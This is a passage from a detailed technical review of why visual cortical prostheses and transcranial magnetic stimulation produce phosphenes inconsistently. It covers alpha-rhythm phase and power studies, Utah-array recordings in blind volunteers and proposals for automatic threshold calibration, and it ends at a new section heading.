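Arieli and colleagues proposed a simple model:

*R*(*x*, *t*) ≈ *A*(*x*, *t*) + *S*(*x*)

where *R* is the activity at place *x* and time *t* on a particular trial, *A* is the average change that the grating causes, and *S* is the initial state on that trial. They compared the response to the ripples from a stone thrown into a wavy sea. They tested the model on all 1,190 trials, and it predicted many of the responses well for tens of milliseconds. The predictions then became worse at the same rate as the ongoing activity normally changes. A measurement of brain state in this tissue would thus be out of date within a fraction of a second.

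In this model, the grating adds the same amount of activity every time, and the total varies because the background does. A wave that lasts longer than 42 milliseconds will be present both before and after the response begins, so the correlation will be high even if the wave doesn't change the effect of the grating. Whether the background affects a phosphene then depends on how later brain areas respond to the signal. A high background will help if they respond when total activity passes some level, but it may make no difference if they respond to the change in activity.

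Heartbeat and breathing also move the cortex and alter the dye signal, which could have created a false correlation. The researchers subtracted these effects, reducing the average correlation between the images and the artefact from 0.8 to 0.02. Anaesthesia is harder to correct for. *Thalamus exhibits less sensory variability quenching than cortex* cites evidence that changes in excitability account for much of the variability in visual cortex and are largest in synchronised states, when the activity of many cells rises and falls together. Anaesthesia often produces such states, so ongoing activity could well have a smaller effect in an alert person.

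This effect persists in awake animals. Ledberg, Montagnini and colleagues (2012), in *Reduced Variability of Ongoing and Evoked Cortical Activity*, recorded LFPs from many cortical areas in primates doing a visual task. The variability of the visual responses was related to that of the ongoing activity and predicted the animals' average response time.

A change in excitability multiplies the response, unlike the wave in the cat model, which is added to it. The same stimulus therefore causes a larger change in one state than in another. This would explain more directly why a fixed pulse produces a phosphene only some of the time.

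### Why averaging over many cells does not remove the variation

Differences in responsiveness between neurons cancel out only if the cells vary independently. If they do, and a pulse drives a thousand cells that are each a little more or less responsive by chance, the total response should hardly change.

Suppose each of *N* neurons has a response with standard deviation *σ*, and any two responses have a correlation of *ρ*. The standard deviation of their average is

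*σ* √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*)

With no correlation, a thousand neurons reduce the variation to about 3 percent of *σ*. With a correlation of 0.1, ten neurons reduce it to 44 percent and a thousand to 32 percent, and adding more won't bring it below that.

Shared variation can cover a large area. The review *How do spontaneous and sensory-evoked activities interact?* notes that, in the cats, activity was highly correlated between neurons as far as 6 mm apart. A Utah array is about 4 mm wide, so a single fluctuation could affect every electrode on it. Stimulating groups of neighbouring electrodes would then reduce the effect of local differences but not of the shared fluctuation.

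*Trial-by-trial variability in cortical responses exhibits scaling of spatial correlations* supports the idea that neurons share variation in their responses in awake mice. The researchers imaged individual neurons in the visual and auditory cortex and measured how much each neuron's response differed from the overall population's. These differences were correlated across space in a pattern unique to each trial, so they were not independent noise.

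The motor cortex recordings in monkeys, however, showed no sign of a shared state. Researchers tested whether pairs of neurons tended to respond to the same pulses and fail to respond to the same others. After accounting for how often each neuron responded, only about 8 percent of 12,419 pairs showed such a relationship, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance. The total number of spikes that each pulse evoked also varied no more than it would if the neurons were independent. This is the most direct test of a shared state with electrical stimulation described here.

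The results may differ because the monkeys sat calmly, or because motor cortex doesn't behave like visual cortex. A weak shared effect is also hard to detect in a small sample of neurons, yet it can matter across a large population. Even a correlation of 0.01 between neurons would make the average of a thousand vary more than three times as much as it would if the neurons were independent. These are good reasons to repeat the test in visual cortex, but they don't justify disregarding the result.

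### The phase of the local field potential

The LFP often rises and falls rhythmically, as the synaptic inputs to many cells strengthen and weaken together. The phase is the position within one cycle. If neurons are closer to firing at certain phases, the same pulse should have more effect then.

Allison-Walker, Hagan and colleagues (2020), in *Local field potential phase modulates neural responses to intracortical electrical stimulation*, report such a relationship. Grani, Soto-Sánchez and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a personalized closed-loop stimulation of the visual cortex*, describe this as preliminary work in rats suggesting that timing pulses by the LFP could reduce the charge they need. They also cite it to support the idea that phase can determine whether a pulse train produces a visual perception. Neural responses in rats can't establish that, because a larger response does not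 necessarily produce a visible phosphene.

*Human hippocampal responses to network intracranial stimulation vary with theta phase* describes a similar effect in people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Theta is a slow rhythm, prominent in the hippocampus. So phase can affect the response to direct electrical stimulation in humans, though this evidence comes from the hippocampus and not the visual cortex, where alpha is the obvious rhythm to examine.

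Grani and colleagues raise the possibility that, even if phase matters, the best phase differs between electrodes. This is plausible because, as Arieli and colleagues point out, the size and direction of an LFP wave have an ambiguous relationship to the activity of the cells near the electrode. A peak at one electrode may therefore mean something different from a peak at another.

### An invented example with a moving threshold

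A simple calculation shows how a change in brain state could affect phosphenes. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose the probability *P* of a phosphene follows the logistic function, another common S-shaped curve:

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−(*I* − *θ*)/*s*))

Here *I* is the current, *θ* is the threshold and *s* is the width of the curve. In this example, *s* is 4 microamperes, and the cortex spends half its time in a responsive state with a threshold of 40 microamperes and half in a less responsive state with a threshold of 50.

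The table gives the results for three currents. The charge is calculated for pulses with phases of 170 microseconds. The last column uses the same formula and value of *K* as the earlier estimate of the activated patch.

| Current (microamperes) | Phosphene, responsive state | Phosphene, less responsive state | Charge per phase (nanocoulombs) | Diameter of patch (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 78% | 22% | 7.7 | 0.52 |
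| 62 | over 99% | 95% | 10.5 | 0.61 |
| 80 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 13.6 | 0.69 |

At 45 microamperes, the person sees a phosphene on half of all trials. An experimenter unaware of the two states would conclude that the threshold was 45 microamperes. The combined curve would be somewhat flatter than the curve for either state, but an electrode with one fixed threshold and more random noise could produce almost the same curve.

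Even if the state were known, the outcome would still be uncertain. At 45 microamperes, always predicting a phosphene in the responsive state and none in the other would be wrong on 22 percent of trials. The state accounts for about 31 percent of the variance in the outcome, and the rest is unexplained.

### Raising the current

The obvious remedy is to use more current. In the example, 80 microamperes makes a phosphene almost certain in both states, and 62 is nearly as reliable. This requires no recordings or model of the brain. Evidence from real neurons gives the approach some support. In the monkeys, an increase of 10 to 20 microamperes was enough to take a neuron's response from 5 to 95 percent of its maximum. The woman with the Utah array also detected most strong pulse trains.

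But a phosphene that always appears may still look different each time. At 80 microamperes, the current exceeds the threshold by 40 in the responsive state and by 30 in the other. If brightness depended on this excess, it would be a quarter lower in the less responsive state, even though the person reported a phosphene every time. The simulator that van der Grinten and colleagues built works in a related way. It calculates the effective current as

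*I*eff = (*I* − *I*₀ − *B*) × *w* × *f*

or zero if the result is negative. *I*₀ is a fixed loss, *B* is the memory trace of earlier stimulation, *w* is the pulse width and *f* is the frequency. The formula has no term for ongoing activity, but a change in brain state could enter it in the same way as *B*. On the other hand, if brightness levels off at high currents, the difference would shrink, and raising the current would solve more of the problem.

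Size could vary too. If the excitability constant *K* were 20 percent higher in one state than in the other, the diameter of the activated patch would differ by almost 10 percent between the two states at any current.

A drawback of raising the current from 45 to 80 microamperes is that the activated area grows by 78 percent, so the patches around neighbouring needles would overlap more.

The charge in each phase rises by 78 percent as well. *Microglia surveillance is directed toward neuron activation during sustained intracortical microstimulation* cites a safety limit of 4 nanocoulombs per phase, and its experiments used 2. All three currents in the table deliver more charge than that limit, as did the average threshold current for the woman with the Utah array, so it can't be a strict boundary for every implant. Safe levels depend on the electrode's size and material and on how long the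 stimulation lasts. Still, there is good reason to avoid unnecessary charge in a device that stimulates through hundreds of electrodes for hours, and stronger stimulation also increases the risk of seizures.

More current does not always produce more activity. In monkeys, the inhibition after a pulse lasts longer as the current rises. *High-amplitude electrical stimulation can reduce elicited neuronal activity in visual prosthesis* reports that very strong stimulation can reduce the response. That experiment stimulated the retina with up to 600 microamperes per electrode, so the effect may arise in the retina and may not occur with a needle electrode in the cortex.

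Adjusting the current to the brain state would avoid some of these problems, but the reduction in current could be small. In the invented example, a device would need about 52 microamperes in the responsive state and 62 in the other to reach 95 percent. Its average would be 57, only 8 percent below a fixed current of 62. If the threshold moved between 40 and 70 microamperes instead, the reduction would be 18 percent. Grani and colleagues point out that analysing brain signals in real time also uses power, in a device whose battery should last at least a day. Whether the extra equipment is worthwhile for detection therefore depends heavily on how much thresholds change from one moment to the next.

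## Magnetic stimulation experiments in sighted people

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) produces phosphenes without surgery. An experimenter holds a wire coil against the back of the head and sends a brief, strong current through the coil. The resulting magnetic pulse passes through the skull and induces a current in the cortex underneath. Healthy volunteers can tolerate hundreds of these pulses, so researchers can deliver long runs of identical pulses near the phosphene threshold and record brain activity before each one. The implant studies lacked such data.

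The phosphenes follow the retinotopic map, as they do with electrodes. A pulse over the upper part of the right visual cortex produces a phosphene in the lower left of the visual field, according to *Spatial Attention Changes Excitability of Human Visual Cortex to Direct Stimulation*. The pulse also bypasses the pathway from the eye to the cortex, so changes in the eye cannot explain why a phosphene fails to appear. Many people don't see TMS phosphenes reliably, including 18 of the 30 participants in *Mapping the visual brain areas susceptible to phosphene induction through brain stimulation*, so most of the evidence comes from a selected group.

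At threshold, the same pulse produces a phosphene on about half of the trials. *Where Are the fMRI Correlates of Phosphene Perception?* explains that this lets researchers compare brain activity with and without a phosphene under identical conditions. The experiments below mostly did this with electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. They focused on the alpha oscillation, a rhythm of about 10 cycles a second that is strong over the visual cortex at rest. Its amplitude is the height of the wave, and its power is a closely related measure of strength.

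### Strong and weak alpha

In *Spontaneous Fluctuations in Posterior α-Band EEG Activity Reflect Variability in Excitability*, Romei, Brodbeck and colleagues (2007) gave blindfolded volunteers identical pulses while recording EEG. The volunteers tended to see a phosphene when alpha was weak just before the pulse, and nothing when it was strong. These changes in alpha were confined to particular sites and happened in less than a second, so gradual drowsiness is an unlikely explanation.

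Alpha power at rest also differs between people, and *Resting electroencephalogram alpha-power over posterior sites indexes baseline visual cortex excitability* (Romei, Rihs and colleagues, 2008) found that it correlated with their phosphene thresholds. This supports a link between alpha and excitability, but it could help only with choosing a person's initial settings and does not explain why one pulse produces a phosphene and the next doesn't.

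Alpha strength is not a complete measure of excitability either. *Seeing in the dark* (De Graaf, Duecker and colleagues, 2017) tested 19 blindfolded people, who opened or closed their eyes on instruction before each pulse. Closing the eyes strengthened alpha, which should have raised the threshold, but the average threshold fell from 38.0 to 35.9 percent of the stimulator's maximum output. Something other than alpha must have made the cortex easier to excite. An implant that raised its current whenever alpha increased would have made the wrong adjustment here.

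In the same experiment, some people's thresholds drifted widely within a session, although the group's average barely changed, from 37.9 percent at the start to 37.4 percent at the end. One person's threshold fell from 43.2 to 30.5 percent, and another's rose from 33.7 to 43.5. De Graaf and colleagues mixed the two conditions from trial to trial so that they wouldn't mistake such drift for an effect of eye closure.

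### The pulsed inhibition theory

Mathewson, Lleras and colleagues (2011) proposed in *Pulsed out of awareness* that alpha reflects inhibition that arrives in pulses, once per cycle. The inhibition suppresses incoming signals during one part of the cycle and eases during the opposite part, so they can get through. In a 10 Hz rhythm, the moments of weakest and strongest inhibition are 50 milliseconds apart.

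The theory predicts that when alpha is strong, whether a person sees a phosphene should depend heavily on the phase at which the pulse arrives. Phase should matter less when alpha is weak, and people should see more phosphenes overall.

*α Phase-Amplitude Tradeoffs Predict Visual Perception* (Fakche, VanRullen and colleagues, 2022) tested both predictions by reanalysing recordings from an earlier experiment on alpha phase. Seventeen people began screening for that experiment, and four of them saw no phosphenes. The reanalysis used data from nine.

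Each of the nine participants completed four blocks of 200 trials. On 90 percent of the trials, they received a single pulse at threshold intensity 1.5 to 2.5 seconds after pressing a button, and they reported a phosphene on 46 percent of these trials. The other 10 percent were catch trials with two pulses 40 milliseconds apart, which should produce phosphenes more often. Participants reported one on 92 percent of the catch trials, which makes it unlikely that they were pressing buttons at random. However, the experiment had no trials without a pulse, so it could not measure how often people would report a phosphene without stimulation.

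The researchers first divided the single-pulse trials into three equal groups by alpha amplitude. People reported phosphenes on 48.2 percent of trials with low amplitude, 45.9 percent with medium and 43.8 percent with high. The decline fits the theory, but the difference is small and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055).

Two features of the method may have made this difference look smaller than it was. The researchers averaged alpha over all 64 electrodes, though the effect may be local. They also readjusted the intensity whenever someone reported phosphenes on more than 75 percent or fewer than 25 percent of 20 trials, which would have partly offset any slow change in excitability.

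### Measuring the effect of phase

To test the effect of phase, the researchers treated each trial's phase as an arrow of length one, pointing in a direction that represents the position in the alpha cycle. They averaged the arrows separately for trials with and without a phosphene. The length of each average is

*L* = |(1/*N*) Σ exp(*iφ*ₖ)|

where *N* is the number of trials and *φ*ₖ is the phase on trial *k*. If the phases are random, the arrows largely cancel and *L* is close to zero. If they are all the same, *L* is one. The researchers added the two lengths together. Since the phases of all trials together were close to random, a large sum means that trials with and without phosphenes clustered at opposite phases. They then shuffled the labels "seen" and "unseen" 5,000 times to find out how large a sum could arise by chance.

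When alpha was strong, the two kinds of trial clustered at opposite phases from 400 to 50 milliseconds before the pulse. The pattern was clearest over the back and front of the head. It was also present when alpha was weak, but was less extensive, and the sum was significantly smaller. Phase is harder to measure in a weak wave, which could have produced this difference by itself. Fakche and colleagues tested this explanation with simulated recordings and rejected it because they found similar phase effects at both amplitudes.

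A more direct analysis gives less support to the second half of the theory. The researchers divided the alpha cycle into nine parts and calculated how often people saw a phosphene in each. Phase had a significant effect, though over the back of the head it was only just significant (p = 0.047). The effect did not differ significantly between strong and weak alpha (p = 0.98).

Over the back of the head, the detection rates at the best phase and the opposite one differed by 16.9 percent of the average rate when alpha was strong, and by 13.3 percent of the average rate when alpha was weak. Each person had only about 25 trials in each ninth of the cycle per condition, so the 3.6-point difference could easily be chance. The evidence that phase matters is therefore stronger than the evidence that it matters mainly when alpha is strong.

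People also produced a larger EEG response after the pulse when they saw a phosphene at an unfavourable phase. Fakche and colleagues suggest that the cortex has to respond more strongly to overcome the inhibition. But the pulse interferes with the EEG, so they discarded the first 150 milliseconds after it. The responses they compared came more than 300 milliseconds later, when some of the activity may have resulted from seeing the phosphene. The recordings therefore cannot show whether the pulse itself excited fewer neurons at an unfavourable phase.

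### What 15 percent means

Fakche and colleagues write that, in the original analysis of these recordings, phase explained about 15 percent of the variability in phosphene perception. This figure may not be a share of the statistical variance, because in their own analysis they calculate "variance explained" as the difference in detection between the best phase and the opposite one, which is a very different measure.

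Suppose the difference is a full 15 percentage points and the probability of a phosphene rises and falls smoothly around 46 percent. It would then range from 38.5 to 53.5 percent. The share of the variance in the yes-or-no outcomes that phase explains is

(*a*²/2) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

where *a* is half the difference, 0.075, and *p* is the average probability, 0.46. The result is about 1 percent. If the 15 percent is relative to the average detection rate, as in the later analysis, the difference is only about 7 percentage points and the share is about a quarter of 1 percent.

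Even on the generous reading, knowing the phase would be of little use for predicting a single trial. Someone who always predicted "no phosphene" would be right 54 percent of the time, and knowing the exact phase and using it as well as possible would raise that to about 55.5 percent.

The true effect of ongoing activity could be much larger. Scalp electrodes measure phase imprecisely, and the researchers measured it 77 milliseconds before the pulse over the back of the head, so it may have shifted by the time the pulse arrived. Phase is also only one feature of brain state. *Spatial Attention Changes Excitability of Human Visual Cortex to Direct Stimulation* identifies where a person directs their attention as another. The remaining variability therefore includes unmeasured brain activity, noise, small movements of the coil and changes in how people decide to answer. The experiment can't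 show how much each contributes.

### Resetting the rhythm with a sound

Fakche and colleagues call their evidence causal, but they controlled only the magnetic pulse and not the phase, so some other process could have influenced both the phase and the phosphenes. Romei, Gross and Thut came closer to controlling the phase in *Sounds Reset Rhythms of Visual Cortex and Corresponding Human Visual Perception* (2012). They played a short tone, which they expected to bring the alpha rhythm to the same phase on every trial, and then delivered a pulse after a chosen delay.

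Nine blindfolded people heard a 14-millisecond tone, followed by a magnetic pulse at one of 19 delays between 30 and 300 milliseconds. The pulse was set to 85 percent of each person's threshold. Reports of phosphenes peaked when the pulse came 75 to 120 milliseconds after the tone, and again at 180 to 225 milliseconds. A wave of 9.6 cycles a second fitted to the results accounted for 82 percent of the variance.

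The 82 percent figure is consistent with the estimate of 1 percent or less for phase because it applies to the averaged curve. Each point on that curve combines 20 trials from each of nine people, which removes most of the randomness of single trials. The curve also covers only about two and a half cycles.

A second experiment with the same people added EEG and some trials with the tone but no pulse. On those trials, the alpha rhythm over the visual cortex lined up with the tone from 50 to 250 milliseconds after it began. Its phase changes closely followed the rise and fall in phosphene reports on trials with a pulse. People with a faster alpha rhythm tended to have phosphene reports that rose and fell faster (r = 0.67). A warning effect alone would not easily explain this match, because expecting the pulse should not by itself produce two peaks 100 milliseconds apart.

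However, a reset alone would not explain all the results. Without a tone, pulses arrive at random phases, so the detection rate should lie midway between the peaks and troughs. In the first experiment, the peaks were above the no-tone rate, but the troughs were not significantly below it. The tone may therefore also have made the cortex more excitable overall. Romei, Gross and Thut acknowledge that the tone may have started a new response at the alpha frequency rather than shifting the existing rhythm. In that case, the experiment would provide less evidence about spontaneous activity.

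### Replications and failures

Fakche and colleagues cite a separate TMS experiment in which people also saw more phosphenes when alpha was weak, and alpha phase also had an effect. The evidence from real visual stimuli is more mixed. *Perception of near-threshold visual stimuli is influenced by prestimulus alpha-band amplitude* (Melcón, Stern and colleagues, 2024) found that alpha strength affected whether people saw a faint stimulus, but alpha phase did not. Similar null results had already prompted Ruzzoli, Torralba and colleagues to plan a multi-laboratory replication of an influential 2009 experiment, described in *An #EEGManyLabs study to test the role of the alpha phase* (2023).

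Pilipenko, McGowan and Samaha (2026), in *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning*, list seven papers that failed to find an effect of phase on visual detection. They instead tested only six people, but with 6,020 trials each. Half of the trials showed a faint striped pattern in visual noise and the other half showed only noise, so they could separate the ability to detect the pattern from a general tendency to say yes.

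Phase affected people's ability to detect the pattern, but not their tendency to say yes. At the best phase, they detected the pattern more often and made fewer false reports. The measure of sensitivity averaged 1.54 and varied by about 0.21 over the cycle. Given their average tendency to say yes, this would raise the detection rate only from about 68 to 72 percent. When the researchers analysed each person separately, the effect was significant in three of the six.

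The researchers also showed the same images twice. People gave the same answer more often when both presentations fell in the better half of the alpha cycle, but only by one or two percentage points. This is probably the most direct evidence that alpha phase affects the consistency of perception.

Alpha power predicted how confident people were, but not how well they detected the pattern. If the same is true of phosphenes, people may report fewer during strong alpha partly because they are less willing to report faint ones. The TMS experiment that Fakche and colleagues analysed could not test this because it had no trials without a pulse.

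The best phase varied between people in the 2026 experiment, partly because the time signals take to travel from the eye to the cortex differs from person to person. A magnetic pulse avoids that delay, and Fakche and colleagues found signs that people shared a best phase when alpha was strong. Some of the failures with real stimuli may therefore not apply to direct stimulation. It is too early to be sure, because there have been few TMS experiments, each on about ten people.

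### From a magnetic pulse to an implant

These experiments make it plausible that brain state affects phosphenes from an implant, but they do not provide settings that an implant could use. Both the sound experiment and the one Fakche and colleagues analysed used a figure-of-eight coil with loops about 70 mm across, while a Utah array is about 4 mm wide. A magnetic pulse probably excites many more neurons than a single needle does. Scalp EEG also combines activity from a large area, so the rhythm it records may differ from the rhythm near one needle.

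TMS and implants also differ in timing. A single TMS pulse is brief enough to fall at a particular point in the alpha cycle, whereas the usual 166-millisecond train for a Utah array spans about 1.7 cycles at 10 Hz. Alpha amplitude may therefore be more useful than phase for an implant, because it can stay high or low for longer than one cycle.

Results at threshold may also not hold for stronger stimulation. *Interactions of transcranial magnetic stimulation with brain oscillations* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which TMS of the motor cortex made muscles twitch. Strong alpha was associated with smaller twitches near threshold, but with larger ones when the pulses were clearly stronger. If the visual cortex behaves similarly, a rule learned from faint phosphenes could fail, or even be reversed, at the currents an implant would use every day.

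Finally, everyone in these experiments could see, and their alpha rhythm had developed with normal visual input. De Graaf and colleagues cite brain imaging in which closing the eyes increased activity in the visual cortex, except in people blind from birth. Alpha may also respond differently in blind people. Those who lost their sight as adults, like both Utah array recipients described earlier, may be more similar to sighted people, but years without visual input could still have changed their alpha rhythm.

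## Recordings from implants in blind people, 2022 to 2025

The magnetic experiments measured brain activity through the skull in sighted people. Utah arrays implanted in blind people, the intended users, record from neurons close to the needles. Since 2022, a group at Miguel Hernández University in Elche, Spain, has used such recordings to work out when a pulse train has produced a phosphene. The group has published much less on whether activity before the train can predict a phosphene.

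### Recording around the pulses

The same needle can pass current into the cortex or record voltages from it, but the voltages used to stimulate are much larger than those recorded. A spike might measure 100 microvolts at the needle, while pushing 50 microamperes through a needle with an impedance of 50 kilohms takes 2.5 volts, 25,000 times as much. Neighbouring needles pick up a smaller version of the pulse through the tissue. Researchers call this unwanted signal the stimulation artifact.

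A recording amplifier magnifies very small voltages, so a large one drives its output to the maximum. While the amplifier is saturated in this way, any neural signal is lost. Software can subtract some artifacts afterwards, but Grani and colleagues point out that this doesn't work when the amplifier has saturated. In that case, they suggest blanking, which means leaving out the data recorded during stimulation.

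Granley, Pogoncheff and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sight*, describe a way to blank the recording only during stimulation pulses. The hardware disconnects the recording electrodes from the amplifier while current flows. Software then fills each gap with a smooth curve (a third-order polynomial) and filters the result to separate the spikes (500 to 5,000 Hz) from the LFP (below 100 Hz).

The usual train has 300 pulses per second, so a new pulse begins every 3.3 milliseconds. The two 170-microsecond phases of each pulse and the gap between them take up 0.4 milliseconds, so blanking only the pulses removes about 12 percent of the recording. The Elche group has also used trains in which each phase lasts 0.4 milliseconds. Those pulses last about 0.8 milliseconds, so blanking them removes about 24 percent. A spike lasts only about a millisecond, so blanking can remove much of it, and fitting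 a smooth curve across the missing section can't recover it. Any artifact that remains can also be mistaken for neural activity, because it repeats 300 times a second and so contains frequencies of 600 Hz, 900 Hz and so on, which the spike filter lets through. Recordings made after the train has ended are more reliable.

Grani and colleagues propose a further check. The artifact should grow in proportion to the current, while activity linked to a phosphene should start to increase only above the threshold. This is sensible, but a saturated amplifier can also stop the recorded artifact from growing in proportion to the current, and neurons near the needle may respond to currents too weak to produce a phosphene.

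Some of the recorded activity cannot be artifact, because it occurred when no current was flowing. In the experiment by Granley and colleagues, one blind participant received 90 stimulation trains, each through one of three electrodes. After each train, the participant kept the phosphene in mind for 3 to 5 seconds, then pictured it again when a sound played. Activity differed from the spontaneous level throughout. A computer program trained only on activity from this recall identified the stimulated electrode correctly 97 percent of the time from activity during the delay and 88 percent of the time from activity during stimulation, compared with 33 percent expected by chance.

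However, the researchers stimulated each electrode ten times in a row. If the recordings drifted slowly over a session, the program could have learned to recognise which run of trials a recording came from, rather than the phosphene. Stimulating the electrodes in random order would have prevented this.

The participant described and drew the phosphene after each run of ten. Granley and colleagues show nine distinct phosphenes, although they mention only three electrodes. If they used the same three throughout, each electrode's phosphene must have looked different from run to run. Some of the difference may come from the drawings, which a sighted researcher refined in discussion with the participant.

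### A psychometric curve from neural signals

Grani and colleagues presented preliminary data from blind volunteers in 2022. In one example, the activity recorded after stimulation rose when the current was high enough to produce a phosphene (40 microamperes). They also built a psychometric curve from neural signals for a single electrode, using currents from 0 to 140 microamperes. They described it as practically indistinguishable from the curve based on the volunteer's answers.

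One way to make such a curve is to choose a cut-off for the recorded activity and count how often each current produces activity above it. This would save a lot of testing because nobody has to ask the person anything. Grani and colleagues cite an estimate that reading and moving through complex surroundings would take at least 625 electrodes.

A matching curve is enough for calibration, but it explains little about why a particular train fails. Suppose that at 60 microamperes the person sees a phosphene on half of the trials, and the neural activity exceeds the cut-off on half. The two curves meet at that point even if seeing a phosphene is unrelated to exceeding the cut-off, in which case the recording would match the person's answers only 50 percent of the time. To explain inconsistency, the recording has to match the answers trial by trial at the same current.

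Grani and colleagues called for more research into which features of the signal are reliable enough for this purpose. Cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve, give reason for caution. Researchers have tried to set those devices automatically using several kinds of electrical response in the nerve, brainstem and cortex, but as of 2022 none of the methods had reached clinical use.

Another option is to record further along the visual pathway. Grani and colleagues cite a monkey experiment in which neural activity in V4, a later visual area, indicated how effective stimulation in V1 had been. Electrodes in V4 would be further from the current, so they should pick up less artifact, but a patient would need a second implant.

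### Automatic threshold search

The 2022 article describes how a device could find a threshold by itself:

1. It sends a train at a starting current, *I*₀.
2. It records brain signals during the train and for up to a second afterwards.
3. If the signals indicate a phosphene, it stores that current as the threshold.
4. If not, it raises the current by a fixed step, Δ*I*, and tries again.

Large steps are faster but less precise. The device can also save time by starting near the last known threshold.

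A search that started at 10 microamperes and rose in steps of 10 would take seven trains to pass the average threshold of the woman with the Utah array. Testing 1,024 electrodes this way would take about four hours at two seconds a train, compared with the 25 hours or more estimated earlier for one round of ordinary tests. If the device started near each electrode's old threshold and needed only two trains, it would finish in a little over an hour.

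The procedure can underestimate the threshold because it stops at the first detected phosphene, and a weak train sometimes produces one by chance. For the Weibull curve from the start of this report, with a true threshold of 60 microamperes and a steepness of 3, a search that starts at 10 and rises in steps of 10 would stop at 50 or below 51 percent of the time, and at 40 or below 27 percent of the time. This assumes that the device detects every phosphene correctly. Halving the step would raise the first figure to 70 percent, because the device would have more chances to stop early. Repeating each current several times would largely solve the problem but would use up some of the time saved.

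### Timing pulses to the local field potential

The other algorithm in the 2022 article tries to make each train more effective by sending it at a favourable phase of the LFP. The device filters the most recent second of the recording to keep frequencies between 4 and 15 Hz, a range that includes the alpha rhythm. It then has to find the phase at the end of this window, where it is hardest to measure because a filter works best with data from both sides of a point.

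The device therefore forecasts how the wave will continue. It uses an autoregressive model, which predicts each value as a weighted sum of the values before it:

*x*(*t*) = *a*₁*x*(*t* − 1) + *a*₂*x*(*t* − 2) + … + noise

With the forecast attached, a calculation called the Hilbert transform produces a copy of the wave shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Comparing the copy with the original gives the current phase. The device sends the train if the phase is the desired one and otherwise waits.

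Grani and colleagues tested the phase estimate on recordings from the visual cortex of a blind volunteer and found an error of ±20 degrees, or less than 6 milliseconds in a 10 Hz rhythm. If the benefit of good timing rises and falls smoothly over the cycle, this error would reduce the benefit by only about 6 percent. The estimate is therefore accurate enough, if good timing has any benefit.

In 2022, Grani and colleagues wrote that phase-timed stimulation through electrodes inside the human cortex remained unexplored. They based the idea on the rat experiment and on magnetic stimulation in sighted people. They did not know which phase was best. If it differed between electrodes, the device would have to send parts of the same image at different moments.

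Waiting for a given phase also limits how often the picture can change. In a 10 Hz rhythm, that phase occurs once every 100 milliseconds, so each electrode could start at most ten trains a second. The usual train lasts 166 milliseconds, so the next could start no sooner than 200 milliseconds after it began, which lowers the limit to five trains a second. The algorithm also needs a one-second window, which for a second after each train would contain artifact and evoked activity as well as the natural rhythm. If the device could not remove them well enough, it would have to wait even longer.

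### Detection, brightness and timing in two volunteers

In November 2025 Grani's group published a larger study, *Neural Correlates of Phosphene Perception in Blind Individuals*, in *Science Advances*. CORTIVIS, the project that runs the Spanish implant trial, wrote about the paper in *New Science Advances paper brings us closer to restoring sight*. Two blind volunteers who had not taken part in the group's earlier work each had a Utah array for six months. The researchers stimulated through one electrode or a small cluster and recorded from the electrodes around it.

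Xing Chen of the University of Pittsburgh, one of four researchers who assessed the results for Science Media Centre Spain, reports that in both volunteers, neural activity was systematically higher when they saw a phosphene. In one volunteer, higher stimulation frequencies and longer pulse trains made phosphenes brighter, and the recorded activity was significantly related to brightness. Both volunteers could see two trains as separate flashes when the trains were about 300 milliseconds apart, and the level of activity was related to whether they reported one flash or two.

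The 300-millisecond interval makes the delay in phase-timed stimulation seem less serious. If a person cannot separate flashes that come faster than about three a second, limiting one electrode to five or ten trains a second would make little difference. The delay could still matter when a device draws a shape by stimulating several electrodes in sequence.

The experts call the relationships significant and the results strong, but they give no trial counts or effect sizes. The number of trials matters a great deal with only two participants, and only one for brightness. The design also matters, because stronger trains produce both more neural activity and more phosphenes. Activity and perception will therefore be correlated across a mixture of weak and strong trains, even if activity doesn't predict perception at any one current. The same applies to brightness when the frequency and duration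 vary, and to double flashes when the interval varies. None of the four experts mentions comparing identical trains.

*Cortical Dynamics of Phosphene Perception* (2025) reports scalp EEG recordings from the 57-year-old woman who received the first array in the trial. She was given ten pulse trains at each of eight currents from 20 to 160 microamperes, plus ten trials with no current, in random order. She saw a phosphene on about half of the 90 trials. The EEG differed significantly between trials with and without a phosphene only in the 4 to 7.5 Hz band, at an electrode on the forehead, about 600 milliseconds after the train began.

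The seen trials must have had higher currents on average, so the difference may partly reflect the current rather than the phosphene. Comparing several frequency bands also increased the chance of a false positive. The researchers attribute the difference to attention and decision-making, not to an early response in the visual cortex. That fits its late timing and position on the head, but it would make the signal a poor guide to what the current did near the needle.

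### What the outside experts thought

John Pezaris of Massachusetts General Hospital, who declared no conflicts of interest, gave the strongest endorsement. He thinks the study appears to have solved two problems: how to calibrate an electrode's current objectively, and how to do so for a great many electrodes. He adds that it does this without an additional implant.

"Solved" still seems too strong, given Pezaris's own reservations. The study had only two volunteers, their results differed somewhat, and six months is too short to show whether the method would keep working through years of scarring around the needles. He expects other teams to try to confirm the findings. He also notes that the study examined individual phosphenes, not shapes or scenes. In its introduction, Science Media Centre Spain goes further, describing a system that adapts to neural responses in real time and has allowed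 the volunteers to recognise some letters.

The other three experts have closer ties to the work. Eduardo Fernández, who led the study, co-supervised Antonio Lozano's doctorate. Lozano now works in Fernández's group, but was elsewhere during the experiments. He particularly praises the removal of artifacts, and says other researchers need to replicate the results in more people. Chen has written several papers with Fernández and is a co-founder and shareholder of Phosphoenix, a neurotechnology company. She expects automatic calibration to let patients start using their implants sooner and at lower currents, which would reduce the risk of seizures. She also sees brightness as a way to convey more information with the same electrodes.

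Chris Klink of the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience, whose laboratory collaborates with Fernández's, points out that patients would still see phosphenes during automatic calibration. Every successful test in the search described above ends with one, so calibrating 1,024 electrodes would produce about a thousand flashes unrelated to the outside world. Klink says developers need to consider carefully how to build this into a device and explain it to patients.

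The evidence also comes largely from one network of researchers. Fernández is an author of the 2022 article, the EEG study, the 2025 paper and *Beyond Sight*. According to UCSB Computer Science, Granley and Grani are two of the three first authors of the 2026 *Neuron* study. This overlap is hard to avoid because few groups have access to blind volunteers with these implants, but it makes replication by other groups more important.

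### Activity before and after the train

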